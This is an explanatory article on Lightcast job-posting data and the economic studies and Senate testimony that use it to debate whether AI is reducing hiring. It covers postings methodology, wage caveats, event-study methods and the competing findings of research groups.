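# Lightcast job-posting data in the debate over whether AI is displacing workers

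## What Lightcast counts, and how its figures reached the US Senate

Lightcast is a US company that collects online job advertisements, or job postings, sorts them and sells the counts. Economists, think tanks and government offices use the counts to follow employers' demand for workers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have also used the counts to study whether AI is displacing workers, meaning that it lowers demand for human labor by doing people's tasks. Displacement can happen through layoffs or, less visibly, through reduced hiring. Postings have fallen sharply since 2022, but how much of the decline is due to AI is disputed. A posting records an employer's stated wish to hire, so the counts don't measure actual hires or layoffs.

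### An Indiana figure in Washington

On July 29, 2026, a Senate subcommittee on employment held a hearing on AI and work. The committee's hearing page, *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026), lists five witnesses. The occasion was S. 3339, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had introduced in December 2025 with sponsors from both parties.

The bill is mostly about data. According to the news report *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the Labor Department would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and develop benchmarks for which tasks machines may take over. The bill would also add questions about AI use to federal surveys and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

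One witness, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center at Indiana University, reported in *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026) that job postings had fallen 41 percent since 2022 in Indiana's AI-exposed occupations and 35 percent in less exposed ones. (AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do.) She also reported that advertised wages had grown faster in the exposed group, by 16 percent against 11. She took this as a sign of "market-based repricing", in which demand falls for some occupations while pay rises in others, rather than of jobs disappearing on a large scale.

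The figures come from *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*, an article by David Waldron in the March–April 2026 issue of *InContext*, the magazine of Rogers's center. The article charts Indiana's monthly job postings from January 2015 to February 2026 and gives the chart's source as "Lightcast jobs postings". Rogers credited the analysis to "research from the Indiana Department of Workforce", meaning the state's Department of Workforce Development. EmployIndy (2026), the Indianapolis workforce board whose president also testified, credited it to the department too.

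Both may well be right about who did the analysis. The two percentages come from web scraping by Lightcast, a private company, but a news story on Banks's website, *AI's biggest impact to Hoosier jobs is at the entry level* (2026), changed the credit to "Indiana Department of Workforce data", so a reader would take them for an official state statistic. The Indiana Department of Workforce Development's own tables of job advertisements, *Real-Time Job Demand* (2026), also give Lightcast as their source.

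Rogers also left out Waldron's point about timing, which matters more than the missing credit. Waldron described the postings as falling from "abnormally high levels during the post-pandemic recovery", so the 2022 baseline is the top of a hiring boom. He granted that the larger fall in exposed occupations looks consistent with displacement, but said it seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out and might just be the end of the boom, which had been especially strong in tech. Rogers did tell the senators that the evidence was mixed and "still emerging", but without the point about timing, they could easily take "since 2022" to mean "since ChatGPT".

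Rogers put the unemployment advantage of AI-exposed workers in 2022 at "a full percentage point", slightly more than the 0.8 points in Waldron's figures. Waldron's rates, which are national and not Indiana's, were 2.6 percent for exposed workers and 3.4 percent for the rest. By November 2025 they were 4.0 and 4.1 percent. Waldron called the closing gap a possible first sign of trouble but thought it was probably too early to blame AI.

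If the more exposed and less exposed occupations each had 100 postings in 2022, they now have 59 and 65, which leaves the more exposed group about 9 percent lower relative to the other. AI might explain that gap. The rest of the decline also affected less exposed occupations, so its cause is probably something that reduced hiring in general.

Another witness, Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gave the subcommittee the missing point about timing. *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026) reproduces a chart that two Google economists made from Lightcast data, which shows postings for the most exposed occupations peaking in spring 2022. She told the senators that this was six to eight months before ChatGPT existed, according to Rev's transcript of the session, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*. She didn't rule out an effect from AI,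 but she thought that any effect so far looks like slower hiring of young people rather than a wave of layoffs, and that the wider economy may account for part of it.

### The company and its names

Older papers call the same data "Burning Glass". Lightcast's *History* traces the company to two firms. Burning Glass Technologies started in 1999 with software that read résumés and predicted which candidate would suit a job, and the firm later began analyzing job postings. Emsi, short for Economic Modeling Specialists, dates from 2001 and grew out of the work of two University of Idaho professors. It specialized in government employment statistics, including estimates of figures that federal agencies withhold.

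Burning Glass and Emsi announced their merger in June 2021, according to Harvard D3's *The Merger of Burning Glass and Emsi*. The investment firm KKR, which already held a major stake in Burning Glass, bought Emsi and combined the two firms as Emsi Burning Glass. The company changed its name to Lightcast in 2022.

The Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit think tank founded in 2021, is separate from Lightcast but uses its data for research. Lightcast says the two are unconnected.

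Because of the merger, "Lightcast data" can mean either job postings or estimates of how many people work in each industry. Rogers's testimony does name the company in a supplement on AI exposure by county, but that supplement uses the employment estimates, while the 41 and 35 percent figures come from the postings.

### From advertisement to data point

Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how the company counts job postings. Programs called spiders visit job boards and company websites, more than 220,000 sources including those no longer in use, and copy every advertisement they find. Employers often advertise one job in many places, so Lightcast compares job title, company, location and similar fields, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. This removes up to 80 percent of the advertisements collected.

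Because of the 60-day window, a long-running advertisement counts more than once. In Lightcast's example, an employer that runs the same advertisement on different sites every day for a year adds six postings to the data. A single advertisement may add only one posting even if the employer hires thirty people through it.

Software then reads each posting and fills in up to 70 fields, such as employer, skills, education, years of experience and salary. For occupation, the field that matters most in the AI debate, it first applies rules written by Lightcast's staff and uses a machine-learning model only where no rule fits. All of a company's postings take the company's single industry code, so a supermarket chain's posting for a software developer counts under retail.

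Lightcast also labels postings by seniority. According to Lightcast's *Job seniority*, the company marks a posting "Junior" or "Senior" when the title or text indicates that level, and "Intermediate" otherwise. In practice, "Intermediate" means that the advertisement didn't specify a level. Some researchers instead define junior postings by the years of experience employers ask for, which can give different results.

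Lightcast also revises its historical data. Every four weeks it runs all its postings through the latest version of its software. This keeps the categories consistent over time, but two researchers who download the same months of data half a year apart can get different numbers.

Changes in collection are harder to handle because they may affect some years but not others. In January 2026 Lightcast (2026) added postings that belong to no particular state and improved its matching of postings to cities. It expected these changes to raise monthly US totals by about 5 percent, starting from January 2023. That is weeks after ChatGPT's release, so comparisons of national totals before and after the release now include a small artificial rise in the later period, which would hide part of a real fall. If the stateless postings are mostly for remote work, which seems likely, the rise would be concentrated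 in the office occupations that score high on exposure. Indiana's totals should be largely unaffected because the added postings have no state.

A smaller break came in June and July 2025, when posting volumes rose. The *Lightcast Postings (US)* notice attributes the increase to new job boards and better scraping.

### Who is missing

Lightcast checks its totals against the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the federal government's monthly survey of employers. It reports that its monthly count has averaged 99.1 percent of the survey's since 2013. That average supports Lightcast's total but doesn't show that every type of job is well covered. The company warns that construction, food preparation, and arts and entertainment may be under-represented, because employers there often fill jobs without advertising online. Coverage of farming, building maintenance and personal services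 is thin for much the same reason.

*How well do online job postings match national sources*, a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compares Lightcast data with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. It finds that the data represent regions considerably better than they represent occupations or industries. This is a drawback for studying AI's effect on jobs, because researchers mostly do so by comparing occupations.

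If coverage of an occupation is thin but constant, the percentage change in its postings can be right even when the level is wrong. Thin coverage is a bigger problem if the missing jobs follow different trends from the advertised ones. Many thinly covered occupations are manual and score low on AI exposure, so when more and less exposed occupations are compared, the less exposed group includes only those manual jobs that employers advertise online.

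### Why analysts use postings anyway

When its web crawlers visit a site daily, Lightcast publishes that site's postings within 36 hours. The data also include the occupation, employer, city and skills. Official sources rarely offer both speed and detail. A companion OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, notes that many countries lack current figures on labor demand broken down by region, sector and occupation.

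The United States has the same gap. JOLTS is monthly, but it measures total demand and the flow of workers in and out of businesses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* argues that it isn't suited to questions about particular occupations. States hold wage records for nearly every employee, which Rogers considers one of the most complete pictures of the labor market. These records cover actual jobs and pay, which postings can't. But they arrive quarterly and generally can't show which kinds of work are shrinking, so Palagashvili asked Congress to add occupations to them.

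Federal surveys that ask businesses about AI also have limitations. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to cover every part of the business, and reported use rose from 10 to 17 percent. Palagashvili also noted that nobody routinely links the answers to data on the same firms' hiring. S. 3339 would add questions to these surveys, and she urged the senators to require linking the answers to hiring data as well.

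In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, an article for Lightcast, Magrini (2025) acknowledges that a job advertisement contains only what the employer chose to include, and that firms may retrain existing staff without advertising. If a company bought an AI system and moved its clerks to other work, the change would not show up in the data until the company did not advertise for a clerk it would otherwise have hired.

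### The trouble with advertised wages

Rogers's "repricing" interpretation depends on both the posting counts and the wage figures, which are less reliable. Only some postings state a salary, and Lightcast leaves the field empty when they don't. Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023) reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*. The employers who state pay have chosen to, and there is no particular reason to think they resemble the others.

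An average salary can also rise without any employer offering more. If a group of occupations has five postings at $40,000 and five at $90,000, the average is $65,000. Removing three of the $40,000 postings raises it to about $76,000. Waldron's exposed group mixes customer service representatives and administrative assistants with software developers and mathematicians, so a similar shift could produce some or all of the 16 percent.

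Rogers also cited evidence of another kind, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis of wages by industry. It found that pay had risen 7.5 percent across all industries since late 2022 and 8.5 percent in the most AI-exposed ones. That difference is in the same direction as the one in the Indiana advertisements but much smaller, at one percentage point rather than five.

### How researchers look for an effect of AI

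The studies in this debate share a few tools, the first of which is the exposure score. Waldron combined several published measures, most of which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can perform, and ranked occupations from 0 to 100. He called an occupation exposed if it scored 80 or more, a cutoff he set to capture the top fifth of workers. Everyone else counts as unexposed, including people in occupations that scored just under 80.

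A high score doesn't by itself mean job loss, because the measures don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. The scores are also estimates, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* accepts as a useful approximation of where AI is entering the labor market, given the lack of better data. In Rogers's own supplement, Ohio County, Indiana, where a casino resort dominates employment, scored surprisingly high, and she advised the senators not to rely on the scores blindly.

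Researchers can use the scores to run an event study, which compares more and less exposed groups in each period before and after an event, here the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The example below uses invented numbers, with bookkeepers as the exposed group and roofers as the comparison. Autumn 2022 is the last period before the release.

| Postings (invented) | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
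|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Bookkeepers, case A | 200 | 200 | 180 | 150 |
| Bookkeepers, case B | 250 | 200 | 160 | 128 |

In case A, postings for both groups are flat before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, bookkeeper postings fall 25 percent and roofer postings fall 10 percent. The 15-point difference is the estimated effect, assuming bookkeeper postings would also have fallen 10 percent without ChatGPT. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so they check whether the two groups moved together before the release, as they did in case A.

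Case B is much weaker evidence about AI, although its numbers are more dramatic: bookkeeper postings fall 36 percent after the release, and the difference grows to 26 points. Before the release, roofer postings held steady while bookkeeper postings were already dropping by a fifth every half-year, and bookkeeper postings kept dropping at that rate afterward. Whatever was reducing them in the summer of 2022 may have continued.

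Fixed effects are controls that remove steady differences, so that like is compared with like. A simple event study has roughly this form:

log(postings) = occupation effect + period effect + gap in that period (exposed occupations only) + noise

There are always more postings for bookkeepers than for roofers, and the occupation effect absorbs that difference. The period effect absorbs whatever affects both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates. This leaves the gap between the groups in each period, which should be close to zero before the release if the trends were parallel.

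Researchers with richer data add a separate effect for each firm in each period. Suppose a bank that mostly advertises for bookkeepers freezes all its hiring in 2023. The researchers then compare its bookkeeping jobs with its other jobs in the same period, so the freeze doesn't skew the result.

By this standard, the Indiana figures are a very rough event study. They compare two groups at two dates, the first at the peak of a boom, and don't control for industry or firm. Waldron's remark that the decline seems to have started before ChatGPT suggests that Indiana may resemble case B.

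### A study from before ChatGPT

Researchers were using these postings to look for effects of AI well before 2022. Magrini and people on both sides of the present argument cite the work of Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, as a precedent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used Burning Glass postings from 2010 onward to follow individual workplaces, such as an office or a plant. They scored each workplace by how closely its workers' tasks matched what AI could then do.

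Establishments with high scores advertised for more people with AI skills during the 2010s. As they did so, they cut their hiring for other positions and changed the skills they asked for in their remaining postings. This half of the paper supports displacement, and it has the advantage of examining the workplaces where AI would replace workers.

The four economists also compared whole occupations and whole industries, and detected no effect of AI exposure on employment or wages. Both findings can be true. If only a few workplaces adopt AI, or if other employers hire the people the adopters no longer seek, hiring can fall at the adopters while the national number of workers in an occupation hardly changes. The economists studied the growth in AI hiring from 2010 to 2018, when "AI" in a job advertisement usually meant that a firm wanted machine-learning specialists to build its own system.

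## The case that AI is already reducing job openings

The current debate over AI and jobs began in August 2025, when three Stanford economists reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. They used payroll records, not job postings. Other economists have since looked for similar declines in Lightcast data, and three groups have found declines that they attribute to AI.

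### Young workers on the payroll

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It covers a fixed set of ADP's client firms up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations.

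The estimated relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose from 13 percent to 16 in a later update and 19 in the 2026 version, partly because the method changed. The earlier figures came from regressions that controlled for firm-wide changes, while the economists used a simpler comparison for the 2026 version. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed group had about 89 at the end and the other about 110, a difference of 19 percent. The same calculation gives 15 percent for July 2025, so the like-for-like increase is four percentage points in eleven months.

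Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed work rather than loss in exposed work. Home health aides are one of the growing occupations in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a tracker that uses the same kind of payroll data.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This is evidence against causes that should affect everyone in an occupation, such as weak demand for what it produces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that hiring rates for more and less exposed young workers moved apart after 2022. A general hiring slowdown would hurt young people most, because more of them are looking for a first job, but it would not by itself explain that difference. Departures don't explain the gap, since young workers in the most exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before.

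The economists' most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its AI model, Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but showed no such pattern where they mostly work alongside it.

The economists don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect, and some of their own results weaken the case. Trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The biggest problem is that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points after controlling for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. With controls for interest rates and remote work as well, the fall was 8 points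 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at the book knowledge they bring to a first job. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

In *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Brynjolfsson argues against the rival theory that interest rates caused the fall in job openings. He says the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, have the least AI exposure.

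Government records that link employers to their employees offer some support. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some of these trends may predate ChatGPT.

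Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job postings to identify firms that had adopted AI. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work, then used the résumés of 65 million workers to track employment at adopters and other firms. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. This comparison is better evidence of AI's effect than one based on occupations' exposure scores, although adopters may differ from other firms in ways besides AI use.

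### Which postings fell

If employers are hiring less because of AI, their job postings should show it. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), tests for this in 285 million Lightcast postings from the start of 2018 to mid-2025.

Exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean replacement, so Liu and colleagues gave occupations a second score, substitution vulnerability, for how likely employers are to replace the worker with AI in practice. They then compared occupations with similar exposure but different vulnerability.

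Suppose AI is equally applicable to the work of data-entry clerks and training managers, but employers can do without the clerks much more easily. In this invented example, postings fall 8 percent for managers and 20 percent for clerks after ChatGPT's release. The 8 percent decline they share could come from anything that reduces demand for office workers, including the end of a hiring boom. Under this method, only the other 12 points count as substitution.

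By this comparison, Liu and colleagues found that postings for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the other half. The difference grew from 6 percent in the first year after the release to 18 percent by the third. It reached 30 percent in professional services and 40 percent in administrative support.

This partly addresses Palagashvili's point that postings for exposed occupations peaked before ChatGPT's release. A bust that hit all exposed occupations equally would not affect the comparison, and the economists found no significant difference in trends before the release. But the result depends heavily on the vulnerability score. If the pandemic boom was larger in occupations scored as replaceable, its end could look like AI replacing workers.

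The paper's results for entry-level jobs cover broad categories. Postings fell 18 percent among jobs that don't require an advanced degree and 20 percent among those that don't require extensive experience. Most jobs don't require an advanced degree, so the first figure in particular is weak evidence about recent college graduates.

In September 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published another study of Lightcast data, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. Dodini and Smith measured the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate, based on what people do with Claude. The share is nearly 5 percent for medical records technicians. Software and web design jobs have some of the highest shares.

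One study compared more and less automatable occupations within the same industry in Texas, so that a slump in the technology industry wouldn't count as an effect of AI. For each additional 10 percentage points in the share of an occupation's tasks that could be automated, postings fell 5 percent by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent by early 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole country.

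But ten points is a large difference. In a related test, Dodini and Smith found that firms scoring 10 points higher before ChatGPT later shifted toward jobs whose share of automatable tasks was 2 points lower. That drop was nearly half the average, so the average must be only a little over 4 percent. At 0.8 percent per point, a typical job category would have lost around 3 percent of its postings. This roughly matches their estimate that AI reduced all Lightcast postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

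The study measures only differences between occupations, so to estimate totals, Dodini and Smith in effect assume that AI had no effect on jobs with no automatable tasks. The true loss is smaller than 2.6 percent if firms used what they saved on clerks to hire more electricians, and larger if uncertainty about AI made them reluctant to hire anyone.

Either way, the estimate is small compared with declines such as the 35 percent drop in Indiana's less exposed occupations. The Dallas study is therefore consistent with AI having caused only a small part of the fall since 2022.

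Dodini and Smith also checked whether the decline came from firms closing or from new firms that need fewer people. They followed only firms that advertised throughout the period, and measured each firm's exposure to AI by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT. Among these firms, the more exposed ones cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and 8 to 9 percent by early 2026, about as much as in the comparison of occupations.

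In follow-up work with Texas state records, they found that AI had affected the employment and earnings of recent graduates and led some students to change what they study. This would supply the missing evidence connecting fewer job advertisements to worse outcomes for workers, but the article gives no figures. New York Fed economists were less convinced by Lightcast data in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

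People also cite evidence from other data sources. Khosravi and Liu (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand*, used 77.8 million postings in 186 countries from LinkUp, a rival of Lightcast. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, they found that exposed firms in advanced economies became over 10 percentage points less likely to advertise any job in a given quarter. LinkUp nevertheless summarizes the paper as showing that firms changed what they hire for more than how much they hire.

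LinkUp's own most striking figure is a 70 percent fall in US entry-level listings from their 2022 peak. At that peak, LinkUp tagged about 60,000 of its nearly 9 million listings as entry-level, or less than 1 percent. Entry-level listings had recovered to the mid-50,000s in 2024, so most of the fall has happened since then. Customer service listings instead fell by about a third from early 2022 and then leveled off.

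### Share prices and AI agents

All of these comparisons start with ChatGPT, a chatbot that at first mostly answered questions. AI agents spread later. They carry out tasks in several steps by running programs and opening files, and can do more of a job on their own. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of agents on job postings, using an unusual measure of exposure.

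The economists start with OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When a model ends its response by calling a tool, such as a program that edits a file, they count the tokens as agentic. They calculate how fast agentic use grows each week.

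Next, they look at how each listed company's share price moves as agent use grows. Over 26 weeks, they fit an equation of this form, with returns measured above the risk-free interest rate:

share return = constant + agentic beta × growth in agentic tokens + market beta × market return + noise

The agentic beta measures the company's exposure. It is high if the company's shares do better than expected from the market's movement in weeks when agent use jumps, and negative if they do worse. The market term keeps a general rally from making every company look exposed. Finally, the economists match companies to their Lightcast postings and test whether those with higher betas go on to advertise fewer jobs.

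Borri and colleagues' main test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent, on September 29, 2025. Agentic tokens made up between 8 and 9 percent of OpenRouter's total in the four months before the release, 21.5 percent by December and 76.8 percent a year after the release. They fixed each company's beta just before the release so that later share-price movements couldn't affect it.

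A company whose exposure was one standard deviation above average (higher than roughly five in six companies, if exposure follows a bell curve) had 4.73 percent lower posting growth over the next six months. When the economists also controlled for exposure to AI use in general, the figure was 4.15 percent, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company. When they compared postings for the same occupation at different companies, it was 3.28 percent. Exposure had no significant relation to posting growth in any month from January 2024 up to the release, so the parallel-trends assumption looks much safer here than in studies that start in 2022.

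The decline doesn't appear in senior jobs, but junior jobs don't stand out from the rest. The table shows the change in six-month posting growth per standard deviation of exposure, controlling for general AI exposure.

| Type of posting | Change for this type | Change for the company's other postings | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% | −4.5% | Yes |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% | −4.9% | Yes |
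| Junior titles | −5.0% | −3.7% | No |
| At most one year of experience | −3.3% | −3.5% | No |

Senior and junior titles each account for only about a tenth of postings, so most of the decline must come from the large middle group. This fits poorly with the idea that AI is mainly reducing entry-level openings.

The sample also covers only 1,784 listed companies and about 18 percent of US Lightcast postings, leaving out small private employers, nonprofit hospitals, and government. And a beta estimated from 26 weeks of share prices can pick up things other than AI. The window for the September betas begins on March 31, 2025, just before April's tariff announcements shook stock markets. Markets rebounded in May, when agentic tokens rose from 0.6 to 1.5 trillion before dropping back in June. A company whose shares recovered unusually well could therefore look exposed to agents. The results hold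 when the economists vary the window from 20 to 34 weeks, but even the shortest window includes most of May.

Independent evidence indicates that the measure captures something about AI. Companies with betas one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their financial filings over the next six months, against an average of 5.5 percent.

Still, the declines are not where one would expect if agents were causing them. Health companies show the largest effect, while technology and telecom companies show little, even though Claude Code is a tool for programmers. The estimated decline is at least as large for production and transport jobs (2.8 percent) as for managers and professionals (2.3 percent). Having many jobs with high occupational exposure scores also does not reliably predict which companies cut postings. The World Bank and Dallas studies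 rely on differences between occupations, so this paper supports their conclusion but not their explanation. Perhaps companies that expect to gain from agents are holding back on hiring for all kinds of jobs until they know how many people they will need.

### Have software postings recovered?

Software development is the obvious place to look for displacement, since it scores high on measures of AI exposure and AI agents are now very good at it. The blog post *Computer Science Jobs in 2026* quotes a Lightcast count from an April 2026 report by CompTIA, a technology trade association. The count was 54,614 postings for software developers and engineers, up 4,361.

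The longer comparison comes from the job board Indeed, which publishes an index of its own postings with February 1, 2020 set at 100. The index for software development jobs, available on the St. Louis Fed's data site FRED as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, rose from 66.0 in February 2025 to 72.1 on May 1, 2026. Postings had grown by about 9 percent but were still 28 percent below their level before the pandemic.

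The end of a hiring boom would more easily explain a return to the pre-pandemic level than a fall far below it. Job postings of all kinds were 4.4 percent above their pre-pandemic level in early 2026, according to Indeed's research arm (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Something has hurt software hiring in particular, but AI is only one possible cause. Companies that hired too many developers in 2021 could also spend years hiring fewer than normal.

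Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI had the largest falls in postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but also the largest rebounds from May 2025 onward. The rebound weakens the case for displacement. AI improved greatly in that last year, so if it were the main influence on postings, those for exposed occupations should have kept falling.

One possible answer is that young people are not benefiting from the recovery. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20 percent. Total postings can rise even as beginners find fewer openings. By November the recovery itself was in doubt. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more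 than 9,000 technology companies from a source other than Lightcast.

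## The case that AI is not yet the cause

Two economists at Google think interest rates explain the fall in job openings better than AI does. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that employers began cutting postings months before ChatGPT came out, just as the Federal Reserve started its most aggressive run of rate increases in forty years. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, published their article in January 2026 in response to the Stanford finding that employment of young workers had fallen in occupations exposed to AI.

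The two economists used 238 million US Lightcast postings from September 2019 to August 2025, covering 767 occupations. They ranked the occupations by the same exposure scores as the Stanford economists, so the two sides agree on which jobs count as exposed but disagree about causes.

### A peak in spring 2022

In a chart that Palagashvili showed the Senate, postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT didn't start the decline, because it only came out at the end of November.

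Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that AI could have had much effect in the months that followed. By June 2023, almost half of the employment decline that the Stanford economists reported for young software developers and customer service workers had already happened. For AI to be responsible, firms across the country would have had to choose a system, secure their data, redesign their work and change their hiring within about six months. OpenAI didn't let firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it launched a version with data protection for companies in August of that year. In late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In the third quarter of 2025, the figure was still only 12 percent.

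The Census figures probably understate AI use, since the question left out AI in other parts of the business. A manager who expects AI to do a job next year can also leave the vacancy unfilled now, before the company uses any AI. That could explain some of the decline in early 2023, but not the decline before ChatGPT.

### What a hiring freeze does to the youngest group

A general hiring slowdown hurts young workers most, and Iscenko and Curto Millet use a hypothetical occupation to show how large the effect can be. The occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year it hires nobody and lays nobody off. The table is based on 100 workers at each age, with retirement after 65.

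| Age group | Workers at the start | Join from the group below | Leave for the group above or retire | Workers a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 26–30 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 31–65 | 3,500 | 100 | 100 | 3,500 |

A one-year hiring freeze would shrink the youngest group, aged 22 to 25, by 25 percent, although the occupation as a whole would shrink by only about 2 percent. The 25-year-olds would turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds would join. Every other group would also lose its oldest members, but people from the group below would replace them. The fall is larger when the youngest group is defined more narrowly. If it ran from 22 to 31, the same freeze would shrink it by 10 percent.

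The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that a fall limited to young workers isn't by itself evidence that AI is replacing beginners. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on why hiring stopped, so the table would look the same if employers had frozen hiring because of AI.

The Stanford economists measure a gap between more and less exposed occupations, so anyone who blames the hiring freeze also has to explain why young people did worse in the exposed ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that hiring fell most steeply there. But a gap could open even if hiring froze equally in all occupations, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and people tend to enter them at 22 or later. If roofers start at 18, a one-year freeze leaves the number of roofers aged 22 to 25 unchanged, because last year's 21-year-olds replace those who turn 26.

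Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this problem in the August 2026 version of their paper. They found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and another among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is smaller and more volatile. Starting ages should differ less within these groups. They also found no meaningful change in the rate at which workers aged out of the youngest group. These checks make it unlikely that aging alone produced the gap, but they don't show what reduced the hiring.

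Job postings offer a check that doesn't depend on workers' ages. If employers were using AI in place of beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the two fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and junior postings leveled off sooner. They used Lightcast's seniority labels rather than the years of experience that employers asked for.

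### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates partly because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, as postings for exposed occupations were peaking. They also note that exposed workers are concentrated in the sectors they consider most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

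They cite a 2020 paper by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which found that changes in monetary policy hit workers in easily automated jobs harder. The paper predates ChatGPT, so its "easily automated" jobs are not necessarily the ones today's AI is good at.

They also note that postings for exposed occupations fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. This is good evidence that employers cut such postings quickly in any crisis, but weaker evidence about interest rates, because the shock in 2020 was a pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, in ADP's payroll records, hiring fell less in the more exposed occupations during the pandemic, so a steep drop in postings for office jobs doesn't always mean an equally steep drop in hiring.

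### Stanford's reply

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used data from the same Zens paper to compare occupations directly, and found that those more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates. They then split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity. In both halves, young workers in the most exposed occupations did worse than average. They acknowledged that the interest-rate data cover broader occupational categories than the exposure scores and don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

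In August they added a statistical control for interest-rate sensitivity, which hardly changed the result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.8 points relative to the least exposed fifth with the control and 17.9 without it. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that produce goods. It may therefore be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks, which is the Google economists' question. The Google economists show only that exposed workers cluster in certain sectors, not how much hiring there fell because of higher rates.

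The later changes are harder to explain with interest rates, because the gap among young workers kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. The end of the pandemic boom doesn't fully explain them either. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022. If the boom were simply unwinding, the relative decline should have stopped around there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

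When the Stanford economists controlled for whatever affected each firm as a whole, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes.

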